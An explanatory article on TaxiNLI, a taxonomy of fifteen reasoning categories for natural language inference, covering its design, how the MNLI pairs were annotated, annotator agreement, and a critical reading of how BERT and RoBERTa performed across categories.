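# TaxiNLI: Somak Aditya and colleagues' taxonomy of reasoning types for natural language inference

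## What is TaxiNLI, and which kinds of reasoning does it distinguish?

Natural language inference (NLI) is a task in which a person or computer program decides whether one short text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is taken as true. If the premise is "Some travelers add Molokai and Lanai to their itineraries," the hypothesis "No one decides to go to Molokai and Lanai" is a *contradiction*, because the two cannot both be true. The hypothesis that some people plan to see Lanai is an *entailment*. The hypothesis that these travelers are rich is *neutral*, because the premise leaves the matter open.

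TaxiNLI is a taxonomy of the reasoning that natural language inference requires, and a dataset labelled with it. Pratik Joshi, Somak Aditya, Aalok Sathe and Monojit Choudhury created it at Microsoft Research India and published it in November 2020 at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning. *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes 15 categories of reasoning and applies them to 10,071 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. Aditya, then a postdoctoral researcher under Choudhury, contributed equally with Joshi and Sathe. Aditya has been an assistant professor at IIT Kharagpur since November 2021, with a research group that builds tests of the logical properties of AI systems because it considers overall accuracy an insufficient measure.

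The existing dataset is MultiNLI, or MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government reports and fiction. For each premise, they paid a crowdworker to write one hypothesis that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, based on the premise and general knowledge of the world. Four more workers labeled each of the 40,000 pairs reserved for development and testing, and the majority among the five votes became the gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs.

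In 2020 the leading NLI systems were pretrained language models, chiefly BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Their developers trained them on large amounts of ordinary text. Anyone could then fine-tune such a model, or train it further, on MNLI's labelled pairs so that it assigned one of the three answers to new pairs. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match the gold label. The best model that Williams and colleagues tried in 2017 reached about 72%. In 2020 Joshi and colleagues measured 90 to 92% for the large version of RoBERTa.

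A score of 90% shows how many pairs a model gets right, but not what the other pairs have in common. MNLI mixes simple paraphrases with pairs that depend on dates, causes or facts about the world. If few pairs involve dates, a model could get them all wrong and its score would barely drop. A few months before TaxiNLI, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) had argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that a single aggregate figure makes it hard to find where a language system fails, and so hard to fix it. Joshi and colleagues needed a list of reasoning types to find out which ones NLI datasets contain, which they mostly lack, and which the best models handle well or badly.

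### Earlier ways of sorting NLI examples

Several such lists already existed. Joshi and colleagues object that other researchers had made them to analyse errors, so the categories often depend on what particular models got wrong. They add that the lists are inconsistent with one another and have uneven, repetitive categories.

The criticism of depending on a model applies best to the Stress Tests. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues read a sample of pairs that one leading MNLI model had got wrong and grouped them by likely cause. Misleading word overlap between premise and hypothesis accounted for 29% of the errors, words like "no" and "not" for 13%, and missing world knowledge for 12%. They found no obvious cause for 26%. They then generated tests for word overlap, negation, antonyms, numbers, length and spelling, but left out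 world knowledge because they saw no easy way to generate examples of it automatically. Length and spelling are not kinds of reasoning, and the errors of a different model might well have led to a different list.

The clearest example of a badly drawn category is "Tricky", from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Yixin Nie and colleagues. People wrote the dataset's hypotheses to try to make a model answer wrongly, and the team then sorted 500 examples from each of three rounds into six types of inference. "Tricky" covered 23% of the examples and includes wordplay, syntactic changes such as reordering, and guesses about what a writer intends. It therefore mixes syntax, which is how words combine into sentences, with pragmatics, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. A model could be excellent at either one and poor at the other, and its score on "Tricky" would still be middling.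 The "Reference & Names" type has a similar fault, because it mixes reasoning, such as working out whom "she" refers to, with knowledge, such as the fact that Ralph is a man's name.

Members of the Adversarial NLI team seem to have reached the same view of "Tricky" independently. In October 2020, within weeks of TaxiNLI's first appearance, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) introduced a finer scheme of 40 tags that splits "Tricky" into four. Inferring "John got bitten" from "Bill bit John" counts as syntactic, while inferring from "mostly positive" that some were negative counts as pragmatic. Wordplay and the assumption that a list is complete each have their own tag.

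The complaint about GLUE is weaker. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark that combines nine language tasks and includes a hand-made diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, with 33 fine-grained labels under the headings of lexical semantics, predicate-argument structure, logic and knowledge. Joshi and colleagues fault this set for lacking temporal and spatial reasoning. It does lack spatial reasoning, but it covers temporal reasoning under logic, with the example that "Mary left before John entered" entails "John entered after Mary left." TaxiNLI also takes much from GLUE, including the factivity category. The two projects differ more in how they use their categories than in what the categories are. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing one model's scores on different categories, since the examples in each are hand-picked, and recommend comparing different models on the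 same category. Joshi and colleagues do want to compare a model's scores across categories, using pairs that nobody wrote with the categories in mind.

Aditya and colleagues also name CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues, among the earlier efforts, but raise no specific objection to it. Their general objection hardly applies, because CheckList's list of capabilities isn't based on models' errors. The list covers capabilities that matter in most language tasks, such as negation, coreference and the order of events, and users write simple test cases for each. A better reason for not reusing the list is that it serves another purpose. It includes fairness and robustness to typing errors, and Ribeiro and colleagues offer it only as a starting point.

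### The design principles and the fifteen categories

Joshi and colleagues state four principles for their own list:

1. Start from the inferences that the NLI task requires, whatever any particular model gets wrong.
2. Keep only categories that do not overlap and that occur often enough in existing NLI datasets.
3. Within each group, list the subcategories that an NLI system needs. For deduction, they took their lead from a 2015 article by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus on the areas of commonsense reasoning where AI systems had had some success.
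4. Stop dividing wherever a definition would become complicated or demand expertise, because non-experts would be applying the labels.

These criteria conflict a little. Starting from the task keeps the taxonomy independent of particular models, but requiring categories to be frequent ties it to the datasets of the time. Keeping the taxonomy simple also loses detail, since TaxiNLI has a single lexical category where GLUE has several. Williams, Thrush and Kiela chose more detail, and one specialist with ten years' experience took several hundred hours to label 3,200 pairs with their 40 tags. Joshi and colleagues do not claim to cover all reasoning. They call their approach pragmatic and neutral between linguistic theories.

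The taxonomy has three top-level groups. In *linguistic* examples, the two texts contain everything the inference needs. *Logical* examples may need some process outside the text, such as linking words to things one could perceive and reasoning about them. *Knowledge* examples need facts that the texts do not supply. (*LiTEx* (2025), a scheme for classifying the explanations people give for their NLI answers, makes a similar main division, between reasoning from the text and reasoning from world knowledge.) The logical group divides into connectives and deductions. The connectives follow *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation* (2019), by Felipe Salvatore and colleagues, who generated artificial sentences about who had visited which place, which is why so many of the examples below concern visits. All the examples below come from Joshi and colleagues, some shortened, except the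 boolean pair, which is a simpler variant of one of theirs with a different hypothesis.

| Group | Category | When it applies | Example: premise / hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic | Lexical | The texts are almost the same, apart from a few added, missing or substituted words | Anakin was kind. / Anakin was cruel. (contradiction) |
| Linguistic | Syntactic | The hypothesis rearranges or paraphrases the premise | Anakin was an excellent pilot. / The piloting skills of Anakin were excellent. (entailment) |
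| Linguistic | Factivity | The hypothesis states something that the premise takes for granted, usually that a thing exists or an event happened | Anakin found the Death Star. / The Death Star exists. (entailment) |
| Logical: connectives | Negation | One text negates a fact in the other | Laurie has visited Nephi. / Laurie didn't visit Nephi. (contradiction) |
| Logical: connectives | Boolean | "And" or "or" joins several statements in the premise, and the hypothesis concerns one or more of them | Jar Jar and Padme visited Anakin's house. / Padme visited Anakin's house. (entailment) |
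| Logical: connectives | Quantifier | The answer depends on words such as "every", "some" or "at least" | Everyone visited Anakin's home. / Padme didn't visit Anakin's home. (contradiction) |
| Logical: connectives | Conditional | The answer depends on an if-then statement | Francisco has visited Potsdam, and if so, Tyrone has visited Pampa. / Tyrone has visited Pampa. (entailment) |
| Logical: connectives | Comparative | The answer depends on a comparison between things | John is taller than Gordon, and Mitchell is as tall as John. / Gordon is taller than Mitchell. (contradiction) |
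| Logical: deductions | Relational | The reader must reason about how people or things in the text are related | Jack and his son went to the circus. / Jack and a stranger went to the circus. (contradiction) |
| Logical: deductions | Spatial | The reader must work out positions or directions | Jack was to the right of Jim, and Jim to the right of John. / John was on the left of Jack. (entailment) |
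| Logical: deductions | Temporal | The reader must work out times, durations or the order of events | Jack was at the shop from 8:00 to 10:00. / Jack was at the shop at 9:30. (entailment) |
| Logical: deductions | Causal | The reader must connect a cause with an effect, or an action with an intention | X shot Y. / Y is hurt. (entailment) |
| Logical: deductions | Coreference | The reader must find out whom or what an expression refers to | Jane didn't visit Janette because she didn't want to speak with her. / Jane didn't want to speak with Janette. (entailment) |
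| Knowledge | World | The answer needs facts about named people and places, history, current events or a special field | Barack Obama lived in the White House during 2009–17. / Barack Obama was the President in 2009. (entailment) |
| Knowledge | Taxonomic | The answer needs to draw on a hierarchy of kinds, or on what things of a kind have | Norman hated all musical instruments. / Norman loves the piano. (contradiction) |

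The Obama pair shows how loosely NLI uses the word "entailment". A sensible reader would conclude that the hypothesis is true, but it does not strictly follow, even given that presidents live in the White House. Michelle Obama lived there in the same years and was not president.

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues label an MNLI pair relational when "my sister" in the premise becomes "my sibling" in the hypothesis, and another taxonomic when a pansy becomes a flower. But a sister is a kind of sibling just as a pansy is a kind of flower, so the taxonomic label seems to fit both. Wang and colleagues put coreference under sentence structure, while Joshi and colleagues treat it as deduction because finding the right referent often requires understanding the events in the text.

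### What the taxonomy leaves out

TaxiNLI has no separate class for semantics, the study of meaning. Joshi and colleagues removed it because the logical and knowledge groups already cover the parts of semantics that NLI needs. *LoNLI* (2021), a follow-up by Ishan Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, adds that a semantic class would be too broad, since it could involve many forms of reasoning.

The original plan for TaxiNLI included counting and arithmetic as a third branch of the logical group. Joshi and colleagues dropped the branch after finding too few examples in a pilot study of MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are image captions. Naik and colleagues had faced the same shortage two years earlier, and took the premises for their number test from a collection of algebra problems instead. Not all NLI datasets have this shortage. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, for which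 people wrote examples to try to fool a model, 38% of the examples that the team analysed involved numbers or quantities.

The taxonomy also omits implicature and presupposition, two staples of pragmatics. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it, as "some guests left" suggests that others stayed. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "Ann stopped smoking" takes for granted that Ann used to smoke. Joshi and colleagues leave both out as too rare. They cite Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, who found in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) that MNLI appears to contain very few such pairs, and who generated more than 25,000 of their own to test models. However, TaxiNLI's factivity category still covers one common kind of presupposition. Wang and colleagues point out that "I recognize that X" and "I did not recognize that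 X" both entail X, and they describe X as a presupposition. The existence of the Death Star is a presupposition too. *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021) later restored the numerical category and added a pragmatic one.

### When a label applies

Joshi and colleagues apply a category only if the inference uses the concept, so a word such as "not" in one of the texts isn't enough for the negation label. They use the pair about Jane and Janette to illustrate coreference. In that pair, "didn't" appears unchanged in both texts, and the difficulty lies in the pronouns.

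One of the Stress Tests shows why this rule is needed. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. This changed no correct answer, but the accuracy of the model whose errors they had studied fell from 74% to about 40% on the genres it was trained on. A scheme that tagged every pair containing "not" would count these failures as negation errors, even though the added words are always true and can be ignored without reasoning about negation.

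Williams, Thrush and Kiela follow the same rule and call it a unique contribution of their work, though TaxiNLI used it slightly earlier. They note that the rule prevents software from assigning the labels by searching for words, so a person has to think through each inference. They conclude that this person must be an expert, whereas Joshi and colleagues trained two non-experts.

Many pairs need more than one category. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "Jar Jar, R2D2 and Padme only visited Anakin's house" and the hypothesis "Jar Jar Binks didn't visit Anakin's shop." The premise entails the hypothesis, since Jar Jar visited only the house and the shop is a different place. The word "and" joins three claims, one for each visitor, so the reader needs boolean reasoning to separate out the claim about Jar Jar. The pair also involves negation, because a reader who overlooked "didn't" would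 give the opposite answer.

The choice of two labels for this pair is debatable. The inference depends largely on "only", which excludes every other place, so one could defend a quantifier label. The instructions for annotators mention "only" among the logical connectives but do not assign it to any category, and they use the same pair to illustrate boolean reasoning alone.

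## How were the examples labelled, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Joshi and colleagues sampled their pairs evenly from MNLI's ten genres and three gold labels, about 1,007 pairs per genre. Before labelling them, the team ran a pilot in which one annotator used a manual defining every category to mark which categories each of about 300 MNLI pairs required. The annotator took a long time to digest the manual, had to keep going back to it, and still understood some definitions differently from how the team meant them. Neutral pairs were especially hard because the hypothesis was sometimes unrelated to the premise. The team then redrew the categories that the annotator kept confusing or that rarely came up, and replaced the manual with a questionnaire.

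Aditya and colleagues hired two non-experts to label the full dataset and trained each one individually, which would have been expensive on a crowdsourcing platform. The annotators practised on random MNLI pairs, and the team then reviewed their labels in batches and talked to them about any problems.

### The two questionnaires

For pairs with the gold label entailment or contradiction, the annotator first judged the hypothesis true, false or "can't say", and then worked through a series of questions, here in shortened form:

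1. Is the premise enough, or do you need outside knowledge? If you need it, is it about particular facts and names, or about which kinds of things belong to which?
2. Did you have to reason about something the premise leaves implicit, or did you only need to know words and recognise paraphrases?
3. If you reasoned, was it about relations, positions, times, causes and intentions, or who is being referred to?
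4. Did the answer depend on words such as "not", "and", "every", "if" or "taller than"?
5. Are the texts almost identical apart from a few words, is one a paraphrase of the other, or does the hypothesis state something the premise assumes?

Annotators could tick several answers to most questions. Those answers determined the category labels, so annotators did not have to keep fifteen definitions in mind at once.

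Neutral pairs had a separate questionnaire, which annotators filled in knowing that the pairs were neutral. It asked whether the two texts shared a general topic, then a subject (such as Obama), then an object of discussion (such as the White House). Only pairs with the same subject went on to the category questions, although in the main text Joshi and colleagues give the condition as the same subject "and/or object".

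The published counts seem inconsistent with the questionnaire. Of 3,201 neutral pairs, Joshi and colleagues list 3,087 with the same topic, 877 with the same subject and 2,843 with the same object. But annotators reached the question about objects only after answering yes to the one about subjects, so the object count should not exceed the subject count. Swapping the two figures would remove the problem, so someone may have mixed up the columns, but that is a guess. Nearly three quarters of the neutral pairs should have no category labels if 877 passed the subject question, but only about one in nine if 2,843 did.

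### What the dataset contains

Of the 10,071 pairs, 2,343 come from MNLI's training set and 7,728 from its development sets. Joshi and colleagues count 3,494 entailments, 3,374 contradictions and 3,201 neutral pairs by gold label, which add up to two fewer than the total. The average pair has 1.6 categories. The released file gives the annotators' own NLI answer beside the gold label.

Lexical and syntactic labels are common, while relational and spatial ones are rare. Only 19 pairs have the taxonomic label (nine entailments, seven contradictions and three neutral pairs). Keeping this category seems inconsistent with the team's principle of keeping only categories that occur often enough, and with its decision to drop arithmetic as too rare.

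The figure of 19 for the taxonomic category may reflect the questionnaire more than MNLI. Annotators reached the taxonomic option only after saying that a pair required outside knowledge, and the questionnaire gave history books, news articles and science books as examples of such knowledge. Few people would put the fact that a pansy is a flower in that group, so annotators could easily have ticked the lexical option instead, which covers replacing one word with another.

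Several categories lean towards one gold label. Syntactic pairs are mostly entailments, and negation pairs are mostly contradictions. Both tendencies follow partly from the definitions, since a paraphrase usually follows from the original, and the annotators were to tick negation when the hypothesis negates a fact in the premise. The causal label is common among neutral pairs because many neutral hypotheses add a motive that nobody could verify. In one example, the premise mentions Nelson's relentless flattery of Franklin Roosevelt, and the hypothesis adds that Nelson wanted political favour. In *LiTEx*, which uses different data, syntactic explanations also go mostly with entailment, and explanations that point to a logical conflict go mostly with contradiction. These leanings make it harder to compare a model's accuracy across categories.

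Joshi and colleagues also found that most categories correlate only weakly with one another, and took this as a hint that the categories are independent. The main exceptions are boolean with quantifier and boolean with comparative. Nearly a quarter of the pairs with both boolean and quantifier labels come from telephone conversations, which make up only a tenth of the dataset. Factivity seldom occurs with any other label except world knowledge. But random labelling errors also weaken correlations, even between categories that do occur together, so the strength of this evidence for independence depends on how accurate the labels are.

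### How closely the annotators agreed

Both annotators labelled the same 600 pairs, and the team compared their labels with two measures. Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance is large for rare labels. Suppose two annotators each tick a category for 10% of pairs. If they ticked at random, they would agree on 82% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly because both left the box empty. Agreement of 91% would therefore give a kappa of only 0.5.

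Intersection-over-union compares the two annotators' whole sets of labels for a pair. It is the number of labels both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator chooses {lexical, negation} and the other {negation, causal}, they share one label out of three, so the score is 1/3. The team averaged this score over all the shared pairs. (The fraction is undefined where neither annotator ticks anything, and the team does not explain how it treated such pairs.)

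The average kappa was 0.226 and the average intersection-over-union was 0.241, so the two annotators typically overlapped less than in the example just given. If each annotator ticks a category 10% of the time, a kappa of 0.226 means that when one ticks it, the other also ticks it only about 30% of the time.

The team also checked the annotators' answers to the NLI question itself, and 86.7% matched the gold label. This is some evidence that the annotators understood the texts and took care, though it doesn't show that they chose the right categories. The figure may also be inflated, because the annotators knew the answer to every neutral pair in advance and the team doesn't say whether the figure includes those pairs. If it does, and they make up about a third of the total, accuracy on the rest would be only about 80%.

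### Is this "reasonable" agreement?

Joshi and colleagues consider the agreement reasonable overall, and promising in most categories except syntactic, relational and world. That assessment seems generous for labels meant to identify the reasoning in individual pairs. The weak agreement on the syntactic label is the most damaging, because it is one of the most common labels in the dataset. Also, only one annotator labelled each of the 9,471 pairs outside the shared set.

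Experts also disagree on this kind of task. Williams, Thrush and Kiela had a second linguist tag 200 of their Adversarial NLI pairs. The two experts agreed on 92% of decisions about top-level tags and 75% of those about finer ones. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement on a rare tag is far higher. They expected the two experts to miss different tags, so they decided to release every tag that either had used on the shared pairs. Linguists might have agreed more closely than TaxiNLI's annotators did, but these percentages don't show by how much.

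Some of the disagreement in TaxiNLI comes from unclear boundaries between categories, which the annotators pointed out. They hesitated between lexical and coreference when the hypothesis replaced one name with another, and between lexical and quantifier when it changed 5,000 to 2,000, because they at first took "quantifier" to include any quantity. They were also unsure where to put idioms and metaphors, and sometimes marked them as world knowledge. The questionnaire allows lexical and syntactic to overlap. For example, both labels would apply if "excellent" became "terrible" in the paraphrase about Anakin's piloting.

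The other complaints were about the texts and the procedure. Many premises made little sense out of context, and the telephone transcripts were full of "uh" and "uhm". The team had kept the exact purpose of the labels from the annotators to avoid biasing them, so the annotators followed the questions literally and did not generalise from the examples until later training sessions encouraged them to. The team believes training reduced this problem but did not remove it.

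### Mistakes, or several routes to one answer?

Low agreement could mean that the annotators were careless, or that a pair has several valid explanations and each annotator ticked a different one. Research on why people disagree about NLI has found evidence of both.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied why annotators disagree about the answer. They examined 450 MNLI pairs that another team had given to 100 annotators each, and 60 more on which MNLI's five annotators had produced no majority. They grouped ten sources of disagreement under uncertain meaning, vague instructions and annotators' habits. The most frequent source was an inference that is likely but not certain, which accounted for 29% of the pairs in their first round. In one such pair, someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods, and annotators had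 to judge whether he thinks it absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment and 35 neutral. Two TaxiNLI annotators who read the nod differently would be unlikely to tick the same kinds of reasoning.

Annotators' habits also affect their labels. Given a premise about empty hospital beds, 97 of 100 people accepted a hypothesis that added "said the report", which was strictly speaking wrong because the premise mentions no report. Jiang and de Marneffe chose pairs on which MNLI's annotators had already split, so their percentages don't hold for MNLI as a whole. They concluded that only experts could apply their ten categories. Two annotators with graduate training in linguistics labelled 110 pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69. Alpha is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, and this version gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels.

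People also differ in their reasoning when they agree on the answer. For *LiTEx*, researchers at LMU Munich and UCLouvain took 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, a dataset in which three people each explain why the gold label is right. One trained annotator sorted the resulting 3,108 explanations into eight categories. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category (78% for entailments, 57% for contradictions and 48% for neutral pairs). In one case, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One argued that people don't normally wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. However, the explanations came after the label, so some may be justifications that played no part in the original judgement.

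When two annotators sorted 201 other explanations from e-SNLI, their kappa was 0.862. Their task was easier than that of TaxiNLI's annotators because they had only eight categories and gave each explanation one label. They could also read the reasoning, whereas TaxiNLI's annotators saw only the premise and hypothesis and had to reconstruct it. If pairs often allow several lines of reasoning, we would expect this difference in agreement.

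Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, two datasets in which annotators explained their own answers to MNLI pairs. When all four annotators gave the same answer, two explanations of it shared a category 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Each explanation has a single category, so these figures are equivalent to intersection-over-unions of 0.76 and 0.62. The annotators also favoured different kinds of reasoning. In LiveNLI, one relied on everyday inferences about the world in 54% of explanations and another in 16%.

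Genuine variation among TaxiNLI's annotators would keep their agreement well below perfect, but it probably doesn't explain a score as low as 0.241. The comparison is rough because TaxiNLI has more categories and allows several per pair, both of which make an exact match harder. Even so, the gap is large enough that unclear definitions and mistakes may also have lowered agreement.

Mistakes are common in NLI labelling. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 MNLI pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, but 37.6% of the pairs had at least one label that was no longer defended by anyone who had chosen it. Discarding labels rejected by the annotators who had given them raised agreement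 (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those that most of the other annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. These pairs also came from a collection on which MNLI's annotators had disagreed, so errors are probably less frequent elsewhere. Even after the checks, some pairs still had more than one accepted label.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data and found that much of the disagreement followed stable differences between annotators rather than being random. That counts against carelessness as the main cause, but the evidence comes from only four annotators. Chew and colleagues add that consistent disagreement does not prove both sides are right, since two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying too much on overlapping words. TaxiNLI has neither written explanations nor a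 second round of judgements, so nobody can work out how much of its disagreement is error.

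## Which kinds of reasoning did the models of 2020 find hard?

Joshi and colleagues trained four models on MNLI's training set and tested them on the 7,728 TaxiNLI pairs from MNLI's development sets. The simplest was naive Bayes, which treats the words in a pair as separate pieces of evidence for each answer and ignores their order. ESIM, from 2017, processes each text in both directions and was one of the strongest NLI systems before BERT. The other two were BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two standard versions, and RoBERTa-large.

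MNLI's "matched" development set has the same genres as the training data, and its "mismatched" set has other genres. The models' overall accuracy on the full sets was as follows.

| Model | Matched | Mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 51.46% | 52.31% |
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| BERT-base | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3% | 90.0% |

For comparison, always giving the most frequent answer scores 36.5% on MNLI's matched test set, according to Williams and colleagues. Naive Bayes clearly learned something, but it may not have learned to compare the two texts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on MNLI's hypotheses alone, and it scored 53.9% on the matched test set without the premises.

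Joshi and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the pairs in each category. BERT improved on naive Bayes more for lexical and syntactic pairs than for the rest, and ESIM showed a similar pattern. The researchers describe the best models as near perfect in some categories, while others remained difficult.

These accuracies are hard to interpret on their own because the average pair has 1.6 labels. If many coreference pairs also need causal reasoning, for example, a low score on coreference could come from difficulty with either.

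### What the regression supports

To separate the categories, Joshi and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a model would answer a pair correctly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × lexical + b₂ × syntactic + … + b₁₅ × taxonomic + c₁ × premise length + c₂ × hypothesis length

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and each category is 1 if the pair has that label and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one label with the others held fixed. For example, a coefficient of −0.5 would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61, lowering a model's accuracy from 84.7% to about 77%. The team also ran a linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the same variables that best separates correct answers from wrong ones.

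They concluded that syntactic, negation and spatial labels strongly predict a correct answer, that conditional, relational, causal and coreference pairs are harder, and that sentence length has no significant effect. Their significance marks support only part of this. A mark means that a coefficient at least this far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time if the variable had no effect.

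| Variable | Conclusion in the text | Significant for BERT | Significant for RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntactic | Easier | Yes | No |
| Negation | Easier | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial | Easier | No | No |
| Conditional | Harder | No | No |
| Relational | Harder | No | No |
| Causal | Harder | Yes | No |
| Coreference | Harder | No | No |
| Lexical | Not in either list | No | Yes |
| Boolean | Not in either list | Yes | Yes |
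| Quantifier | Not in either list | No | Yes |
| World | Not in either list | Yes | Yes |
| One of the two lengths | No significant role | Yes | Yes |

Of the seven categories that Joshi and colleagues single out, three have a mark for BERT and only negation has one for RoBERTa. The other four could still matter. Spatial and relational pairs are rare, so their coefficients are uncertain, and a real effect could easily miss the threshold. But the regression gives no good reason to call spatial reasoning easy or coreference hard. World knowledge deserves discussion more than either, since it has a mark for both models.

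The statement about length is also doubtful, since one length term is significant for both models (at the 0.01 level for BERT). The team may have meant that the coefficient is small. But if they measured length in words, even a small coefficient could matter, since −0.02 per word adds up to −0.5 over 25 words.

Some of the significance marks could be false positives. The regression tests 17 coefficients, and if no variable had an effect, the chance of at least one mark at the 0.05 level would still be roughly 58% (treating the tests as independent). BERT's boolean coefficient passes only that level, so it is weak evidence. Its negation, causal and world coefficients pass the 0.001 level and would remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

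K, Sathe and colleagues (2021), three of whom helped create TaxiNLI, later summarized its results in *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*. They write that BERT and RoBERTa do poorly on categories such as causal and coreference but learn negation easily. BERT's scores support the claims about causal reasoning and negation, but neither model's scores support the claim about coreference.

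### Hard reasoning or a hard answer?

The regression includes categories and lengths but not the gold label. Negation pairs are mostly contradictions and syntactic pairs are mostly entailments, so a category's coefficient may partly measure how easy its most common label is to predict.

A category can look harder than another just because its mix of gold labels is different. Suppose a model gets 90% of contradictions and 75% of neutral pairs right, whatever reasoning they need. It would score 87% on a category that is 80% contradiction and 20% neutral, but 79.5% on one that is 30% contradiction and 70% neutral. Joshi and colleagues noticed that one gold label is especially common among lexical and syntactic pairs, and that accuracy on those pairs is also high, but they didn't add the gold label to the regression. The released data include predictions from naive Bayes, ESIM and BERT (but not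 RoBERTa), so anyone could now add it for those three models.

The questionnaire for neutral pairs probably adds to the problem, because it left pairs without a shared subject unlabelled. These pairs help set the baseline against which the regression measures every category. They are probably easy, since a model can detect that the texts have little to do with each other, and the first version of the TaxiNLI paper mentions that ESIM did well on them. The causal category contains many neutral pairs, but in all of them the hypothesis stays close to the premise. Those are likely to be the most confusing neutral pairs in MNLI.

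Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, cite TaxiNLI as an example of a test that labels existing pairs with the phenomena they involve. They point out that high scores on such a test are also hard to interpret, because a model may have learned the skill or may be exploiting accidental patterns in the data.

Negation is the clearest example of a category where a model would do well merely by answering "contradiction" when it saw certain words. Gururangan and colleagues found that words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in MNLI, and suggested that crowdworkers often negated something in the premise to produce a false hypothesis quickly. They call accidental regularities like this annotation artifacts. In TaxiNLI's 1,376 negation pairs, K and colleagues found "not" 543 times, "no" 302 times and "never" 172 times.

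A model that can reason about negation should be able to classify pairs that contain negative words but aren't contradictions. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) divides MNLI pairs by gold label and by whether they contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with one of these words. Entailments with these words are also rare in the training data, making up only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs in that experiment. In some of the template tests in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, adding "not" to the hypothesis made RoBERTa more likely to predict contradiction even when the right answer was entailment.

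None of this evidence uses TaxiNLI's labels, and a pair can contain "never" without requiring reasoning about negation. Still, it gives reason to doubt that the models' high accuracy on negation pairs means they had mastered negation.

However, *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports some evidence that the newer models, BERT and RoBERTa, don't exploit artifacts. When the premise was removed from MNLI pairs, they scored 35.5% and 35.2% on the matched set, about the same as always giving the most frequent answer (35.4%), while one older model still reached 45.2%.

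When the premise was missing, BERT and RoBERTa didn't answer from the hypothesis alone, but they could still use clues such as "never" when they have both the premise and the hypothesis. Inputs without a premise are unlike anything in their training. If a model that exploits such clues gave nearly the same answer to all of these inputs, I would expect it to get much the same scores.

The evidence of shortcuts is stronger for ESIM. Gururangan and colleagues split MNLI's test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. In the matched set, ESIM scored 86.2% on the first group and 59.3% on the second. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in difficulty, because the first group also contains legitimate inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal".

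Artifacts explain less well why causal pairs were hard. In MNLI, "because" is a sign of a neutral hypothesis, so it should help a model with the many neutral pairs in the causal category, but only slightly, since it appears in just 4.1% of neutral hypotheses.

Another possibility is that people also find the causal pairs difficult. Whether a premise establishes someone's motive is often a matter of judgement, so a model's answer may be reasonable even when it differs from the gold label. TaxiNLI's annotators matched the gold label about as often as BERT did. Joshi and colleagues don't report whether the annotators missed the same categories as the models, but the annotators' released answers would make it possible to check.

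### How much can 19 examples show?

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues also estimate the accuracy for each category with a Bayesian network in which every category influences whether the answer is correct. They report a sharp drop in accuracy for pairs that need taxonomic knowledge, but the dataset has only 19 such pairs.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 11 percentage points for an accuracy of 60% on 19 pairs. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 82%, so the model's true accuracy could be below 50% or nearly as high as BERT's overall accuracy. A single pair changes the score by more than five points. The actual uncertainty was probably larger, because the models were tested only on the development pairs, about three quarters of the dataset.

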